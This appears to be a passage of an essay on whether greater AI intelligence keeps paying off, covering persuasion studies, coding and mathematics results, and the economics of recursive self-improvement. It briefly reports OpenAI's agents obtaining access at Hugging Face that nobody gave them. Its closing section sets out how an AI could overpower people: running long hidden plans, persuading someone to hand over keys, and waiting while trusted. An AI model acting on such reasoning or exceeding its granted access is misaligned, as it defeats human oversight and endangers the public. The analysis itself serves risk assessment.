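Both brains and surroundings matter. A brilliant child who never learned to read would discover little physics, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home learns far less than a child raised in the same home. The argument about single brains is also limited, because companies have designed and built airliners, though no single brain has, and an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. As for Tooby's law, one language model can now write programs, prove theorems and argue about politics. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that the case for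 an intelligence explosion requires only that intelligence exist in the ordinary, fuzzy way that other concepts do.

In a March 2026 statement that the economist Noah Smith quotes in Asia Times, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. Such a ratio has a best possible value. Increasing it, he says, is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round there is little left to gain.

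In a guessing game, for example, a player who tries the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time needs about 500 guesses on average to find the right one. A player who asks yes-or-no questions that split the remaining numbers roughly 70 to 30 needs 11 or 12 questions, and a perfect player, who always splits them in half, needs about 10. Once a player knows to split the numbers, playing perfectly saves only one or two questions.

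Nobody knows whether people are that close to perfect in science or strategy. Chollet accepts that individuals are not quite at the limit and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. Smith replies that people working together must compress what they know into explanations others can follow, while a computer can use a pattern too complicated to explain. Language models, for example, learned to write fluently even though researchers had spent decades looking for simple principles behind human language and made little progress.

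### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the public should worry about AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its intelligence. Technology, rather than better brains, made people more powerful than their ancestors, and AI likewise makes its users more powerful. An AI system's own power depends on what people let it control. An operator can limit even a highly intelligent system by withholding passwords or requiring a person to approve its actions.

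Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real-world tasks can be done much better than humans already do them. Election results depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The distinction between intelligence and power is useful, but intelligence is also a means of getting power. An agent that is good at finding software flaws can obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. People also tend to give capable agents more access, because an assistant that has to ask permission for everything saves them little time. Even if chance decides most of the outcome, a small advantage can be valuable to an agent that bets on thousands of forecasts.

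### Pay at the top of the ability range

Human careers provide some evidence on whether greater cognitive ability keeps leading to greater success. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,387 Swedish men with their scores on cognitive tests taken for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men earning just below them.

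The study measures how able high earners are, which is different from how much able people earn. Suppose that each point of ability adds the same amount to everyone's pay, and that 1% of people, picked at random, also win an enormous prize. The top 1% of earners would then be the prizewinners, whose average ability is the same as everyone else's. They would score lower than the people just below them in income, even though an extra point of ability still adds the same amount to pay at every level. Luck, ambition and family connections could have had a similar effect in Sweden. The Swedish military also reported scores in only nine bands, so a very clever man and someone like John von Neumann would get the same score.

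Studies that start with people's measured ability and then look at their outcomes find less evidence of a plateau. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) examined data on 48,558 people in the United States and Britain and found no point at which more ability stopped being useful. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) followed people who had scored in the top 1% as children. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter.

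All of this evidence comes from the narrow range of human ability, so it cannot show what happens far above that range. But it gives little reason to think that the benefits of greater intelligence stop within it.

### Persuading people

Persuasion is a better test because researchers can compare AI directly with the best people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system, usually for about 15 minutes. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

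| Persuader | Preparation | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | – | about 9.7 |
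| AI | – | 13.9 |

Among people, persuasive skill appeared to level off just below 10 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, did little better than talented amateurs, and the improvement after coaching was not statistically significant. The AI systems did much better, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect, so the plateau reflected human limits rather than a limit on how persuasive an agent can be.

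The advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI systems gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to similar limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, opinions shifted roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

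The returns to extra claims therefore diminish. Tripling the number of claims added about 4 points, so if the pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims. At the same number of words per claim, the participant would have to read about 5,700 words, for more than 20 minutes. The participant's attention would then be the limit, and a more intelligent writer could overcome it only by making each claim more persuasive.

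In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people who give a few pence to charity may not think they are acting against their own interests.

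The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI system that needed lasting public support would have to keep talking to people, though it could talk to millions at once. If it needed only one official to approve one request, the effect would have to last just a few minutes.

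### Writing software and proving theorems

Programming has a clearer bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Making coding 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by 30% if coding had originally taken up about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. This estimate is rough because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest effect found, a 180% increase, and more coding activity does not always mean more useful code.

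The lack of extra downloads probably has another cause. Users have limited time, so a new program may only take users from an old one. People may already have almost all the software they want of the kinds that exist. An agent that could both write and test programs would increase releases further, but people would have no more time to use them. By contrast, an agent that wrote a program to break into computers would not need customers or a manager's approval.

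Pure mathematics has fewer obstacles, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 research-level problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer be used to measure whether models are still improving.

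Models have since worked on unsolved problems. Asia Times reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in a formal language, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their importance.

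These results show no sign that returns to intelligence in mathematics level off at the human level. They are weaker evidence about fields where it takes a year to find out whether an answer is right.

### Reinvesting intelligence

Human ancestors could use their intelligence to cook food and teach their children, but not to redesign their brains. An AI system can help build its successor, and if the successor is better at this work, it may improve the next one even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build itself might increase the risk of people losing control of it.

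The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could continue for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can delay the rest, and that hardware will reach physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. One of his examples comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

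The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Density doubled about every two years, for a total of about 21 doublings over the period, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Density thus doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If every doubling of density had raised research effort by more than a fifth of a doubling, progress could have sustained itself even though ideas were getting harder to find. AI systems now do some research, which denser chips did not do in those decades.

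Thorstad also disputes a specific claim, that growth will continue until machines are many times more intelligent than people. He gives good reasons to doubt it, but an AI system might become dangerous after much less improvement.

### When growth sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In their simpler models, the condition is

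r × e × s > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, s is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms improve by 1%, and e is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. An algorithm that is twice as good needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same capability.

The product is the strength of the feedback. If it is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, and the total never exceeds twice the first, as in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar quantity and calls it a reproduction number. An epidemic grows in the same way when each patient infects more than one other person. The strength of the feedback can rise above 1 before anyone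 notices progress accelerating, and progress can be fast even if it never does.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. By their estimates, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

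Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual effect. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped software engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently estimated that the company's models made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold rise is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

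At 9% per point, the product of r, e and s is about 0.56. The feedback would not sustain itself, but it would still make long-run progress more than twice as fast as without feedback, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3.

The conclusion also depends heavily on uncertain numbers. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9%. The 9% is also an average, which can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose by only half over the first ten ECI points, then reached four times its original level over the last six. Each of the last six points would then have raised productivity by about 18%.

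AI companies are using AI much more in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart in a post by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But a company can spend more without getting proportionately more research done.

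Even feedback above the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI can improve only some parts of training a model, the other parts will limit the gain, just as slow experiments limit a fast thinker. Experiments need chips, and some new algorithms work well only in very large training runs. AI might therefore become much better at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at work that needs judgement.

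More capable models could relieve some of these shortages by earning money to buy chips and data. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of the obstacles overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What it would take to overpower people

An AI system trying to overpower people would be in a contest, so it would need only a lead to win. People could use AI to defend themselves, which would narrow the gap unless the attacker was much more capable than the AI systems those people trusted. Like Ord, Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could widen the gaps between rival developers.

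Some defences work however intelligent the attacker is. A one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, is mathematically unbreakable, so extra intelligence doesn't help an attacker break it, just as it doesn't help anyone beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. But the attacker can try to get the key another way, such as by persuading someone to hand it over. Defenders benefit from this saturation only if they also find and close the other routes.

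Taking control of a country would also involve many steps, such as gaining access to computers, hiding from investigators and securing electricity. If the plan took 100 steps and any mistake would expose it, an agent that made mistakes at 1% of steps would succeed 37% of the time, and one that made a tenth as many would succeed 90% of the time. An improvement that hardly changed the agent's score on a test of single steps could therefore greatly increase the danger. People can reduce the danger by adding independent checks, which add steps to the plan and make each mistake more likely to expose it.

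Physical bottlenecks would slow such an agent and give people time to respond, but only if they knew they were in a contest with it. An agent that people trusted could wait while they built more data centres and robots for it to use.
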